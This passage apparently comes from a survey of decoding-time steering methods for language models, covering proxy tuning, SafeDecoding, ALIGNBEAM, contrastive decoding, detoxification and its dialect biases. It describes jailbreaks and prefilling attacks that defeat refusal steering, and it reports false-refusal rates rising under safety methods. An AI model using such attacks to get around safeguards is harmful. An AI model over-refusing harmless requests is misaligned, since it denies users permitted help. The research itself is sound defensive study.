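Proxy tuning can also produce tokens that the base model would almost never choose. One expert had learned to put four hash signs before its final answer, and more than 99.7% of the proxy-tuned models' answers followed this format. If the program had first truncated the base model's distribution, as DExperts does, it might have removed the hash signs. Truncation could also remove refusals, because an untuned model may give "I cannot" a very low probability after a list of hateful sentences.

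#### Strength and cost

Liu and colleagues also varied α on a set of misleading questions. The share of true answers rose with α, but the share of informative answers peaked at α = 0.4. They suggest that stronger tuning makes the model decline to answer more often.

Running the three models one after another took about 2.4 times as long as running the chat model alone at 13 billion parameters, and about 1.5 times as long at 70 billion, because the small models add proportionally less time to a larger base model. Running them at the same time on separate GPUs nearly eliminated the delay but required three GPUs instead of one.

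### SafeDecoding: steering the first two tokens

Chat models already refuse most openly harmful requests. Attackers therefore use jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *SafeDecoding*, noticed that a successful jailbreak makes "Sure" the most likely first word, while words that open a refusal, such as "I" and "Sorry", remain among the top candidates. Their method raises these words as follows:

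1. Before deployment, the developers collect the model's own refusals of 36 harmful requests and train a copy of the model on them. This copy is the expert.
2. At each of the first two tokens of an answer, the program ranks the candidates under both models and finds at least five that are near the top of both lists.
3. It gives each of these tokens a new score, p + α · (p_expert − p), with α = 3, and normalises the scores.
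4. After two tokens, the original model writes the rest alone.

The original model also serves as the anti-expert. The rule also uses differences between probabilities instead of ratios. If "Sure" has a probability of 0.8 under the original model and 0.1 under the expert, its score is 0.8 + 3 × (0.1 − 0.8) = −1.3. If "I" has probabilities of 0.1 and 0.7, its score is 0.1 + 3 × (0.7 − 0.1) = 1.9. A negative score can't be a probability, but greedy search just picks the token with the highest score, so the answer begins with "I". If a token is rare under both models, its score stays close to its original probability, even if the ratio between the two probabilities is large.

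Xu and colleagues tested six kinds of jailbreak. On Vicuna, a 2023 chat model with weak safety training, one attack's success rate fell from 100% to 4% and another's from 100% to 0%. No attack succeeded more than 9% of the time. Vicuna's score on MT-Bench, a test of how well a model follows instructions, fell only from 6.70 to 6.63 out of 10. The score of Llama 2's chat version fell from 6.38 to 6.07. Generation took 3% longer on Llama 2 and 7% longer on Vicuna. The slowdown was far smaller than with proxy tuning because the expert runs for only two tokens.

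The success rates come from a program that counts an answer as safe if it contains a phrase such as "Sorry, I cannot", whatever follows. This is a weakness, because Xu and colleagues found that 31 of 250 answers first refused the request and then agreed to it. But GPT-4's ratings of the answers' harmfulness, on a scale from 1 to 5, also improved greatly. For the attack whose success rate fell to 4%, the average rating fell from 4.7 to 1.12.

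### False refusals and attacks that skip the opening

A model can also become safer by refusing too much. Wang, Zhu and Cheng (2025), in *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding*, measured this with XSTest, which includes harmless questions on sensitive topics. They also tried a prefilling attack, in which the attacker writes the first 20 tokens of a harmful answer and has the model continue. The table shows their results for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. SSD is their method, and "full training" means training the large model itself to recover from a harmful opening.

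| Method | False refusals (judged by a model) | False refusals (phrase matching) | Successful prefilling attacks | Mathematics score | Time per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 20.0% | 26.8% | 34.2% | 15.9 | 1.00× |
| SafeDecoding | 28.4% | 65.6% | 34.6% | 14.6 | 1.03× |
| Full training | 29.6% | 49.2% | 4.5% | 11.6 | 1.00× |
| SSD | 20.8% | 30.4% | 5.8% | 13.7 | 0.89× |

SafeDecoding increased false refusals and didn't stop the prefilling attack at all. Its expert had learned to refuse at the beginning of an answer, which doesn't help if the harmful answer has already begun. The difference between the first two columns suggests that many of SafeDecoding's answers contained a refusal phrase but still helped the user.

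SSD uses a much smaller expert, a version of TinyLlama with 1.1 billion parameters, which Wang and colleagues trained to stop even after a harmful opening. Simply replacing SafeDecoding's expert with this one didn't work, because a low α gave too little protection and a high α made the large model much worse at mathematics.

SSD therefore adjusts the strength according to how well the two models agree. The small model drafts several tokens, and the large model checks them in a single pass. This technique, speculative sampling, is normally used only to save time. SSD also counts how many of every seven tokens come from accepted drafts. If the share is high, the request is probably harmless, and SSD chooses among tokens that both models rank highly. If it is low, SSD also considers tokens that only one model ranks highly, so that it can produce a refusal.

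The mixing rule is the same as SafeDecoding's, but with smaller values of α. At α = 0.3, the new score is 70% the large model's score and 30% the small model's. When the models disagree, α = 0.8 changes the weights to 20% for the large model and 80% for the small one.

SSD is faster than using no defence because the large model often accepts several drafted tokens at once. On the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, it cut the time per token by 29%. But the model's mathematics score fell from 32.3 to 26.5, compared with 31.5 under SafeDecoding. Wang and colleagues describe usefulness as "largely intact", which fits their ratings of general answers better than this result. The small model, with 1.1 billion parameters, is poor at mathematics, and it still has a 30% weight when the two models agree.

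### Combining models with different vocabularies

The methods described so far add or average scores token by token, so the models must share a vocabulary, as GeDi's guide and base model must. This requirement often rules out the best available expert. Two recent methods work around it.

*Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) combines models at the level of bytes, the units in which computers store text. All text is made from the same 256 possible bytes, whatever tokens a model uses. The paper applies proxy tuning to Llama 3.1 8B, with a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 chat model as the expert and its untuned version as the anti-expert. The combination consistently beat both the untuned Llama model and the small expert.

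Chawla, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *ALIGNBEAM*, translate between vocabularies instead. They target specialist models, such as those for medicine or finance, whose additional training has weakened their safety training. A small chat model, the anchor, supplies the refusals. At each step, the program turns the anchor's 50 most likely tokens into text and looks up each piece in the specialist's vocabulary. If a piece corresponds to a single token, its new score is the average of the two models' probabilities. The default version skips pieces that need several tokens, which are about 12% of all pieces when the models come from different families.

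If the anchor gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.8 and the specialist gives it 0.05, the average is 0.425. If the anchor gives "Sure" 0.02 and the specialist gives it 0.7, the average is 0.36, so "Sorry" ranks higher. A token outside the anchor's top 50 cannot be chosen, however likely it is under the specialist.

The program normally steers the first six tokens of three candidate answers. The specialist then completes them alone, and a small judge model picks the safest. In tests on five models, the average refusal rate on a set of openly harmful requests rose from 38.1% to 91.5%. On WildJailbreak, which hides harmful requests in longer and more elaborate prompts, it rose only from 19.5% to 21.0%. Chawla and colleagues note that steering the start of an answer only partly blocks harm later in it.

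For the finance model, refusals on WildJailbreak fell from 42.7% to 33.2%. The program counts refusals by matching phrases from a list, and Chawla and colleagues argue that the steered model still refused, but in words that weren't on the list. They write that the benchmark's judge confirms this, but in their results the share of answers the judge rated safe also fell, from 43.2% to 41.4%.

The anchor's tendency to refuse too often also carries over to the model it guides. With Llama 3.1 8B, an untuned model, the refusal rate on XSTest rose from 5.6% to 40.0%. This figure may overstate the problem, because XSTest also contains prompts that a model should refuse. On OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless prompts that look harmful, the refusal rate rose from 11.0% to 22.3%. Changing the anchor's weight hardly affected this rate, which suggests that a better anchor would help more than a different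 weight.

Generating three candidates took about five times as much computation, and generating one took about twice as much. The reported loss of ability was only 0.4 percentage points on mathematics and on medical questions, but Chawla and colleagues measured it with one candidate and most of the safety results with three.

#### Longer answers and reasoning

The number of tokens a program has to steer depends on the model. On Llama 3.1 8B, steering three tokens was enough to raise the refusal rate for openly harmful requests from 30.4% to 92.7%. When the program steered only six tokens of the mathematics specialist's output, the model began with a refusal but then gave the harmful answer. Chawla and colleagues had to steer 20 tokens, and its refusal rate still reached only 80.6%.

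This could be a serious problem for reasoning models, because the first six or even 20 tokens would be part of the reasoning, long before the answer. Steering every token would avoid this, but the computation required would grow with the length of the reasoning, and a weak expert could interfere with each step. The *ALIGNBEAM* tests don't settle this, because none of the five main models was a reasoning model and all the prompts were single requests of at most 200 tokens.

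### Access to the scores

All these methods need the base model's probabilities at each step, and providers can restrict access to them. For GPT-3, the top 100 probabilities were enough to generate whole continuations. When Liu and colleagues tried proxy tuning on GPT-3.5, OpenAI's interface returned only the top five and couldn't continue a partly written answer.

They therefore limited the test to multiple-choice questions about recent news, which need only a one-letter answer. The expert was a Llama 2 model further trained on news articles that a search had found for the questions. It answered only 37.2% correctly by itself, but adding the difference between its scores and the untuned version's to GPT-3.5's scores raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 54.2% to 56.5%. A much weaker model can thus supply information that a stronger one lacks, but the test did not cover longer answers.

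Anyone can apply the full rule to an open-weight model, but whoever controls the decoding can also remove or reverse the adjustment, because it doesn't change the base model's weights.

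## Contrastive decoding: subtracting a weaker model

Contrastive decoding uses existing models, whereas DExperts needs two small models trained on labelled text. *Contrastive Decoding* (Li, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) pairs a large model, the expert, with a much smaller one from the same family, the amateur. Small models produce more repetition, contradictions and off-topic text than large ones. If the amateur gives a token a higher probability than the expert does, that token is likely to contribute to one of these faults, so the method lowers its score.

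Contrastive decoding was designed to reduce dull or incoherent text, not harmful text. It makes an insult less likely only if the amateur model favours the insult more than the expert model does. Later researchers adapted the method to reduce toxicity by deliberately making the amateur toxic.

### The score and the plausibility constraint

Each candidate token x gets this score:

score(x) = log p_expert(x) − log p_amateur(x)

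A beam search then looks for the continuation with the highest total. Suppose the text so far is "The film was dull. The film was", and the two models give these probabilities:

| Next word | Expert | Amateur | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| dull | 0.60 | 0.80 | −0.29 |
| long | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.69 |
| shot | 0.10 | 0.02 | 1.61 |

Greedy search on the expert alone would choose "dull" again. "Shot" has the highest contrastive score and could lead to "shot in Lisbon". Li and colleagues found the same reversal on Wikipedia text. Repetitive text had a higher average log probability per token (−0.79) than human text (−3.20), so a search for probable text ends in repetition. The contrastive score was higher for human text (0.62) than for repetitive text (0.21).

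This score fails in two ways when used alone. In one example, the text already mentions Honolulu and Hawaii, and a good next token is "1961", which has a probability of 0.1 under the expert. The token "NetMessage" makes no sense there, and its probability under the expert is only 3 × 10⁻⁹. But that is roughly 40,000 times its probability under the amateur, 8 × 10⁻¹⁴, so it gets the highest score of all, 10.6.

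The opposite failure is a low score for a token that is obviously right. The tokenizer splits "unicorn" into "unic" and "orn". After "unic", both models give "orn" a probability of about 0.99, so its score is only 0.0006, and many bad continuations score higher.

The plausibility constraint fixes both failures by masking every token whose probability under the expert is less than a tenth of the top token's. The min-p filter in the Antislop sampler uses the same rule. In the Honolulu example, the top token has a probability of at least 0.1, so the threshold is at least 0.01, more than three million times the probability of "NetMessage". After "unic", the threshold is about 0.099 and all tokens other than "orn" have a combined probability of only 0.01, so "orn" is the only candidate left and is chosen despite its low score.

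Without the constraint, the perplexity of GPT-2 XL's texts rose from about 18 to about 200,000. The texts were gibberish with little repetition, so they got the maximum diversity score of 1.0.

The constraint only determines which tokens are eligible. The original score then ranks those tokens by the ratio of the two models' probabilities, however probable each token is under the expert. In the film example, a word with an expert probability of 0.061 could outrank one with 0.60.

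### Blocking repeated phrases as a special case

The amateur can be a non-neural model, such as an n-gram model, which predicts the next token by counting what followed the same few tokens earlier. If the counts come from the text generated so far, contrastive decoding becomes a penalty on repeated n-grams.

A trigram model used as the amateur predicts each token from the previous two. In "The film was dull. The film", the phrase "the film" has appeared once before, followed by "was". The model might therefore give "was" a probability of 0.9 and spread the remaining 0.1 over 50,000 other tokens, or 0.000002 each. Subtracting the logarithms of these probabilities lowers the score of "was" by about 13 points relative to every token that hasn't yet followed "the film". Lowering the amateur's temperature, which means dividing its logits by a number below 1, widens the gap. At a temperature of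 0.1 the gap is about 130 points, which effectively bans "was". Li and colleagues point out that as the temperature approaches zero, the method approaches the usual rule against repeated n-grams.

The plausibility constraint makes this version less strict than the usual ban on repeated pairs. That ban would forbid "orn" the second time a text mentions a unicorn, and the model would have to misspell the word. With the constraint, "orn" is still the only candidate, so the model can choose it.

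Contrastive decoding generated poor text when the amateur was an n-gram model. The texts scored only 0.73 on MAUVE, a measure of how closely a set of generated texts resembles human ones, while those made with a small neural amateur scored 0.91 to 0.94 in the main tests. An n-gram model makes so many mistakes of its own that they are a poor guide to the expert's mistakes.

### Tests on news, Wikipedia and stories

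The main experiments paired the 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's OPT model with the 125-million-parameter version, and GPT-2 XL with GPT-2 small. The models continued the first 32 words of a news article, a Wikipedia article or a story for 256 tokens. The amateur received only the last token of the prompt, which weakened it further and so favored text that fits the prompt.

Diversity here is the product of the shares of distinct 2-grams, 3-grams and 4-grams. Coherence is the similarity between numerical summaries of the prompt and the continuation. Each cell gives the results for news, Wikipedia and stories.

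| Model and method | Diversity | Coherence |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-13B, greedy search | 0.08 / 0.03 / 0.02 | 0.65 / 0.63 / 0.51 |
| OPT-13B, nucleus sampling | 0.92 / 0.92 / 0.93 | 0.62 / 0.55 / 0.48 |
| OPT-13B, contrastive decoding | 0.94 / 0.91 / 0.89 | 0.69 / 0.69 / 0.62 |
| GPT-2 XL, greedy search | 0.04 / 0.02 / 0.01 | 0.65 / 0.62 / 0.49 |
| GPT-2 XL, nucleus sampling | 0.94 / 0.92 / 0.94 | 0.60 / 0.57 / 0.46 |
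| GPT-2 XL, contrastive decoding | 0.92 / 0.89 / 0.83 | 0.69 / 0.69 / 0.64 |

Contrastive decoding scored highest on coherence in every case, and its text was almost as varied as text from sampling. But repetition can easily inflate the coherence score. Greedy search scored higher than nucleus sampling because it repeated the same sentence, which kept the text on topic.

The human judgments are therefore better evidence. Crowdworkers judged contrastive decoding more coherent 2.6 times as often as nucleus sampling, averaged over the two models and three kinds of text. For fluency the ratio was only 1.4, and they chose nucleus sampling more often for GPT-2 XL's stories, 49% to 40%.

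Contrastive decoding can produce text that is coherent but false. In one example about a Sonic the Hedgehog game, the text from nucleus sampling drifted into a mock email and a singer's career. The text from contrastive decoding stayed on topic, but it described a 1992 expansion pack for *Sonic CD*, which came out in 1993.

The method worked best with the largest expert and the smallest amateur. This pairing also adds little computation, since the small OPT model is about 1% of the size of the large one. Unlikelihood training reduces the same kind of repetition by changing the model's weights, whereas contrastive decoding changes neither model.

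Contrastive decoding doesn't help with every task. With a small summarisation model as the amateur, it produced worse summaries than plain beam search. Li and colleagues explain that both models' most likely summaries are already good, so subtracting the amateur removes quality instead of faults.

### The same formula with a toxic amateur

The original score has no setting for the strength of the subtraction. O'Brien and Lewis (2023), in *Contrastive Decoding Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models*, added one, β, and kept the plausibility constraint:

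z_new = (1 + β) · z_expert − β · z_amateur

This is exactly the rule for DExperts with only an anti-expert. The two methods differ only in what they subtract, a weak model or a toxic one. In terms of probabilities, the rule is:

p_new ∝ p_expert · (p_expert / p_amateur)^β

With β = 0.5, the products in the film example are 0.52 for "dull", 0.28 for "long" and 0.22 for "shot", so greedy search still repeats "dull". With β = 1, they are 0.45, 0.40 and 0.50, so greedy search picks "shot". As β grows, the result approaches the original score.

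In the DExperts experiments, using only an anti-expert doubled GPT-2's perplexity, probably because the online comments it was trained on differ from other text in more than toxicity. Later methods partly avoid this problem by using the base model as the amateur and changing only its input.

#### PREADD: a toxic prompt

*PREADD* (Pei, Yang and Klein, 2023) requires no training and runs the base model twice at each step, once on the ordinary prompt and once on the same prompt preceded by a sentence saying that the text contains stereotypes, threats or swearing. It then doubles the first run's log probabilities and subtracts the second run's, which is the rule above with β = 1.

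On the 1,000 most toxic prompts in Gehman and colleagues' collection, this lowered the average toxicity of OPT-6.7B's continuations from 0.375 to 0.299. On random prompts the reduction was smaller, from 0.152 to 0.134. Simply telling the model not to write toxic text raised the average on the toxic prompts from 0.375 to 0.441. OPT-6.7B had not been trained to follow instructions, so mentioning toxic text probably made it more likely.

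Human raters judged 400 continuations of the toxic prompts from each method. They labelled 43.8% of the PREADD texts toxic, compared with 56.0% of the plain model's. They labelled 56.5% of the PREADD texts fluent, compared with 61.5% of the plain model's. In an earlier trial, raters compared 100 pairs of texts and more often found the plain model's text both more fluent and more relevant. Pei and colleagues dropped the pairwise design because it penalised small differences between texts that were good enough.

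They also subtracted a prompt announcing gender stereotypes and measured how far the probability of a female pronoun was from 0.5 for 40 occupations. The average distance fell from 0.201 to 0.157. But the individual results suggest that the subtraction made female pronouns more likely in general, rather than removing stereotypes. Their probability rose for 33 of the 40 occupations. It moved closer to 0.5 for mechanics, from 0.28 to 0.51, but further away for hairdressers, from 0.70 to 0.75, and for supervisors, from 0.56 to 0.68. Eight of the ten occupations that already leaned female moved further from balance. The average still improved because most occupations had leaned male.

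PREADD sampled from the whole vocabulary, without a plausibility constraint. At strengths above about 2.5, the texts tended to become incoherent as nonsense tokens gained probability, the same failure as in the "NetMessage" example. Pei and colleagues recommend removing unlikely tokens first.

#### DetoxiGen: a trained prefix

In January 2024, Niu, Xiong and colleagues replaced the written prompt with a trained one in *Parameter-Efficient Detoxification with Contrastive Decoding*. Their method, DetoxiGen, places 100 artificial tokens before the text and trains their vectors on about 160,000 toxic comments. The model's weights stay the same, so one copy in memory can serve as both the generator and the toxic amateur.

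DetoxiGen applies nucleus sampling's cut first and then subtracts probabilities instead of logits:

p_new = p + α · (p − p_toxic)

The program sets negative results to zero and rescales the rest. With the recommended α = 5, a token with a probability of 0.30 normally and 0.40 under the toxic version gets 0.30 + 5 × (−0.10) = −0.20, so it is removed. The same happens to any token that is at least 1.2 times as probable under the toxic version. No token's probability can grow more than sixfold before rescaling, so a tiny probability can't become a large one.

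On GPT-2 Large, DetoxiGen reached a toxicity probability of 0.115 with a perplexity of 27.54, compared with 0.128 and 32.41 for DExperts. Its perplexity was about half that of DExperts with only an anti-expert. This suggests that a model with a toxic prefix stays closer to the base model than a fully retrained model. Niu and colleagues likewise found that pairing a model with its own toxic version worked better than pairing it with a toxic version of a larger or smaller model.

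DetoxiGen's lead in toxicity is less certain. The figures for the older methods are identical to those from 2021, so Niu and colleagues presumably copied them. Perspective API had changed in the meantime, and when Deng and Raffel rescored the older methods, plain GPT-2 scored only 0.257 and GeDi 0.055. If DetoxiGen's score comes from the newer classifier, the method cut toxicity by a little over half and did worse than GeDi.

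#### Soft contrastive decoding: rewriting the training data

Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxification for LLM*, published in April 2026, use the contrast to clean training data before another model learns from it. They prompt a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters to rewrite hateful sentences without the hate. The amateur is a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, which they trained on the same hateful sentences. At each step, the program works as follows:

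1. It measures the distance δ between the two models' next-token distributions.
2. It turns δ into a strength between 0 and 1: α = ln(1 + δ) / (1 + ln(1 + δ)).
3. It finds the tokens that the toxic model favours most over the base model. Their number is α times the size of the vocabulary, within set limits.
4. It subtracts α times the absolute value of the toxic model's logit from each of these tokens and leaves all others alone.

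If δ is 1, α is about 0.41, and a selected token with a toxic logit of 10 loses 4.1 points. The method is "soft" because it lowers scores where ordinary contrastive decoding would mask tokens, and because it does little when the models agree. The last step is mathematically odd because adding the same number to all of a model's logits changes the penalty but not the model's probabilities.

The program samples several rewrites of each sentence and keeps the one that best combines low toxicity with similarity to the original. Shao and colleagues then trained GPT-2 XL further on the selected rewrites. The rewriting leaves Qwen's weights unchanged. Because the further training changes GPT-2 XL's weights, the final model needs no control during generation.

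The model's toxicity probability fell from 0.54 to 0.18. The abstract gives the starting point as 0.42, but that is the score of the best competing methods. For hatred of disabled people, a category missing from the training data, the probability fell from 0.40 to 0.19. Most of the reduction seems to come from the contrast. In a simpler setup with one version per sentence, training on text rewritten by prompt alone gave 0.48, and adding soft contrastive decoding gave 0.26.

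The trained models wrote duller text, although the first version of contrastive decoding was meant to make text less monotonous. GPT-2 XL's perplexity rose from 17.5 to 21.5, and its Dist-3 score fell from 0.46 to 0.22. Llama 2 7B's perplexity rose from 7.5 to 18.4. Soft contrastive decoding had almost no effect when a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model did the rewriting.

### Gains in reasoning

O'Brien and Lewis tested whether subtracting a weak model also improves problem solving. Their expert was the 65-billion-parameter version of Meta's first LLaMA model, and their amateur had 1.5 billion parameters. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the expert alone solved 51.0% with greedy search. Contrastive decoding solved 57.7% with β = 0.25, 56.8% with β = 0.5 and 44.6% with β = 1. A 7-billion-parameter amateur made the results worse at β = 0.5.

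Contrastive decoding gave no consistent improvement unless the model wrote out its reasoning. The model also copied less of the question into its answers, which may help because copied text adds nothing to a solution. In a sample of 100 problems, arithmetic errors rose from 4 to 8, while missing steps fell from 22 to 20 and misunderstandings from 24 to 21. These differences are too small to establish much, but the method also didn't improve calculation alone in a separate test.

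Accuracy fell on some other tasks. It dropped from 72.2% to 69.9% on TriviaQA, which asks for facts, and the 30-billion-parameter model dropped from 66.4% to 62.8% on a commonsense test. The same model's accuracy rose from 6.9% to 8.1% on a set of harder mathematics problems, but accuracy fell slightly for the other three model sizes. O'Brien and Lewis suggest that the method amplifies what the expert has learned better than the amateur has, so it can't help with problems that neither can solve.

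### When both models know the answer

Contrastive decoding can also do harm when both models can answer correctly. Chang, Peng and colleagues (2024) call this "obvious blindness" in *Explaining and Improving Contrastive Decoding*. In their example, the clues in a question point to bees. Both models give "bees" a high probability, but only the stronger model also gives weight to "invertebrates", a poor answer because many invertebrates can't fly. Subtracting the weaker model's scores moves "invertebrates" to first place.

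Suppose "bees" has a probability of 0.6 under the expert and 0.5 under the amateur, and "invertebrates" has 0.08 and 0.001. Both words pass the plausibility threshold of 0.06. The ratios are 1.2 for "bees" and 80 for "invertebrates", so "invertebrates" gets a much higher original score. It still scores higher with β = 0.5, at 0.08 × √80 = 0.72 compared with 0.6 × √1.2 = 0.66 for "bees".

When both models know the correct token, contrastive decoding still picks it if the expert is so confident that no other token passes the constraint, as with "unicorn". It may pick a less likely alternative instead if that alternative passes the constraint and the amateur gives it almost no probability. A stricter constraint would preserve more correct answers but leave less variety.

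Chang and colleagues attribute the problem to bad extrapolation. If a token's logit changed linearly with the logarithm of model size, subtracting part of the amateur's logits from the expert's would give the logits of a much larger model, up to a common factor. With an expert of 6.9 billion parameters and an amateur of 70 million, subtracting half of the amateur's logits would simulate a model of about 680 billion parameters. If the logit of "bees" rises from 8 in the amateur to 9 in the expert, and that of "invertebrates" from 1 to 7, the extrapolated logits are 10 for "bees" and 13 for "invertebrates". In a real model of that size, the rise of "invertebrates" would presumably have levelled off.

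One method fits curves to the probabilities from models of several sizes, then retrains the weaker "amateur" model so that the subtraction follows these curves. With this method, a 6.9-billion-parameter model had lower perplexity on two tests than the 12-billion-parameter model from the same family.

For the same reason, the two models should be trained on the same text. Otherwise the subtraction also penalizes words that the amateur favors only because its training text was different. If the amateur produces "Biden" much more often than the expert does, the combined output may name Trump as president in 2022.

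### The dispute over invented objects in images

Models that process images and text sometimes describe objects that aren't in the image. Visual contrastive decoding (VCD) tries to prevent this by running the model again on a noisy copy of the image and subtracting the resulting logits from the original ones. In theory, the noise makes the model rely more on associations learned in training, such as chairs appearing around tables, and the subtraction counteracts those associations.

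Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, argue that the reported improvements have other causes. The usual test, POPE, consists of questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?", and half of the correct answers are "Yes". On one set of images, the model LLaVA-1.5-7B answered "Yes" only 39.2% of the time. VCD raised this to 46.4%, and accuracy rose from 87.1% to 88.6%. On another set, where the model already answered "Yes" too often, VCD made it do so even more often, and accuracy fell from 80.9% to 78.0%.

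The noisy image mostly leads the model to answer "No" rather than to invent objects, so subtracting its scores favours "Yes" regardless of what the picture shows. As a control, Yin and colleagues changed the answer to "Yes" whenever the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" were close. On the first set of images, this crude rule reached 89.6%, more than VCD. PREADD similarly improved gender balance because it pushed in one direction and most cases leaned the other way.

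The plausibility constraint is the other cause. Many experiments compared VCD, which includes this constraint, with plain sampling, which doesn't. Suppose the correct answer "No" has a probability of 91.2% and "Yes" has 8.8%. Plain sampling gets this wrong about one time in eleven. The constraint removes "Yes" because 8.8% is less than a tenth of 91.2%, so the answer is always right even without the subtraction.

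Yin and colleagues conclude that the gains are "entirely unrelated" to preventing invented objects, but their sampling results don't fully support this. VCD was more accurate than the constraint alone in all nine comparisons, by 0.1 to 1.2 percentage points. On average, the constraint accounts for about 70% of VCD's gain over plain sampling. Some of the rest may come from the push towards "Yes", but this experiment doesn't measure how much. With greedy search, VCD made image descriptions worse, raising the share with an invented object from 21.6% to 25.4%.

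This criticism mostly doesn't apply to the reasoning results, because O'Brien and Lewis used greedy search both with and without contrastive decoding. They also tested the constraint by itself. It helped when the model wrote one solution, but not when they sampled many solutions and took the most common answer. The full method still helped in that case.

A July 2026 follow-up by other critics supports the objection. *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (Bendre, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) compared 257 wrong "Yes" answers from LLaVA with 3,453 correct ones. VCD raised the log-odds of "Yes" by an average of 3.32 for the wrong answers and 3.60 for the correct ones. It made "Yes" more likely for 96.5% of the wrong answers.

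They trace this to information that the two runs share. A simple classifier could still detect from the noisy run's hidden states whether the object was present, so much of that information cancels in the subtraction, and the remaining shift has little to do with the picture. Adding one fixed number to the score of "Yes" for every question gave 86.9% accuracy, higher than any of the three contrastive methods they tested.

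Bendre and colleagues also replaced the contrastive adjustment with random noise of similar size while LLaVA described images. LLaVA invented an object in 51.4% of descriptions with noise, 57.2% with VCD and 50.0% with plain greedy search. With SID, a method that hides the most informative parts of the image from the amateur, the share was 51.8%, compared with 51.5% for matching noise. SID beat the plausibility constraint alone (53.4%) on LLaVA, but not on the two newer models tested.

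## What detoxified models lose: dialect and identity terms

Most of the detoxification tests described so far measured toxicity and fluency on ordinary web text. Two audits from 2021 also measured how well detoxified models handle harmless text that is written in African American English (AAE) or mentions minority groups. In both audits, detoxification had reduced performance on these kinds of text more than on other text. AAE is a dialect common among Black Americans, though not all of them use it and some other people do. Researchers compare it with white-aligned English, the English typical of white users in the same kind of source, usually Twitter.

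### Four methods on two dialects

Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, detoxified GPT-2 Medium in four ways. One was further training on non-toxic comments, which changes the model's weights. The other three, PPLM, GeDi and an output filter, leave the weights unchanged. The filter generates ten texts and keeps the one that a classifier rates least toxic. All four methods used the same public collection of labelled online comments as training data, and Liu and colleagues also used it to train the small models in DExperts.

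Xu and colleagues first calculated each model's perplexity on existing tweets, including pairs that express the same content in AAE and in white-aligned English. A third set contained 1,000 harmless tweets with words such as "gay" or "Muslim". Perplexity rose most on toxic tweets, as intended, but it also rose on harmless ones. With PPLM, it rose by a factor of 2.1 on harmless white-aligned tweets and 4.3 on the tweets that mention minorities. The output filter has no perplexity result because it acts on finished texts and doesn't change the next-token probabilities.

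Xu and colleagues used Perspective API to decide which tweets were harmless. The classifier overrates the toxicity of African American English (AAE), so it probably excluded some harmless AAE tweets that the detoxified models would have handled worst.

They then varied GeDi's control strength, ω. At ω = 0, GPT-2's perplexity on AAE tweets was about three times its perplexity on white-aligned ones. At the strongest setting in this test, it was almost 400 times as high. Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so GeDi had reduced the average AAE token's probability by a factor about 130 times as large as the factor for white-aligned tokens. A few words can produce most of such a gap. If the penalty divides the probability of one token in a 20-token tweet by 10⁴⁰, the tweet's perplexity rises a hundredfold. At the recommended ω = 30, the perplexities were nearly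 infinite, so Xu and colleagues used 0.3 when they compared GeDi with the other methods.

The second test used crowdworkers, since people reading a model's output never see these probabilities. The models continued the first halves of 50 AAE tweets and 50 white-aligned tweets, and three of them compared each continuation with one from plain GPT-2. All four methods reduced toxicity, but more than 80% of annotators found GeDi's text less relevant to the prompt, and every method except further training made the text less fluent. Quality was consistently lower on the AAE prompts, where annotators preferred GeDi's text for relevance only half as often as on white-aligned prompts. For example, GeDi continued one AAE prompt with "Mine uh unlimited number of vistors u".

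Fifty prompts per dialect is a small sample, but the results point the same way as the perplexities.

### From a label to a missing word

The losses in these audits vary by social group and begin with how people label the training data. Banning a token can also remove harmless words that start with it, but those losses depend on spelling.

Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, examined two widely used collections of labelled tweets. In one, the more a tweet resembled AAE, the more likely crowdworkers were to mark it offensive (a correlation of 0.42). A classifier trained on these labels wrongly labelled 46.3% of inoffensive AAE tweets as offensive, compared with 9.0% of inoffensive white-aligned tweets. These error rates treat the crowdworkers' labels as correct, so they leave out harmless tweets that the crowdworkers had wrongly marked offensive.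 Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, also found systematic racial bias in classifiers they trained on five sets of tweets.

Perspective API had the same problem at the time. It gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" a score of 95%, although the two sentences can mean the same thing in AAE.

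A classifier can learn to treat identity terms as toxic even when every training label is right, because abusive comments often name the group they attack. In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) found the word "gay" in 3% of toxic Wikipedia discussion comments and in 0.5% of all comments. About 9.6% of the comments in their test set were toxic. If the same share holds for the whole collection, the chance that a comment containing "gay" is toxic is 0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005, or about 58%. A classifier that relied on this word alone would therefore label "I am a gay man" toxic, and early versions of their classifier gave that sentence an unreasonably high toxicity score.

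A guided decoder turns this association into a penalty. Suppose the base model is continuing "My brother is" and gives "married" a probability of 0.5, "tired" 0.4 and "gay" 0.1. In DExperts, the expert and the anti-expert might agree on the first two words, while the anti-expert gives "gay" three times the probability that the expert does. With α = 2, DExperts multiplies the probability of "gay" by (1/3)² = 1/9. After renormalisation it is about 0.012, so the model writes this harmless sentence about one time in 80 instead of one time in ten.

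A dialect is spread across many words, so the penalty applies at many positions. If it halves the probability of each of ten AAE words in a text, the text as a whole becomes about a thousand times less likely. When the prompt is in AAE, the words that fit best are often the ones with the largest penalties. This probably explains why the detoxified models tended to change the subject or write nonsense.

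### When the classifier and the readers disagree

The other audit, *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* by Welbl, Glaese and colleagues at Google's DeepMind (2021), tested a larger model, with 1.4 billion parameters, and compared the automatic scores with human judgement. One method removed documents from the training data if Perspective API scored them above a threshold. The strictest threshold, 0.05, left only 22% of the documents. The audit also used PPLM and an output filter that generates up to four texts and stops at the first one that a separate classifier labels as safe.

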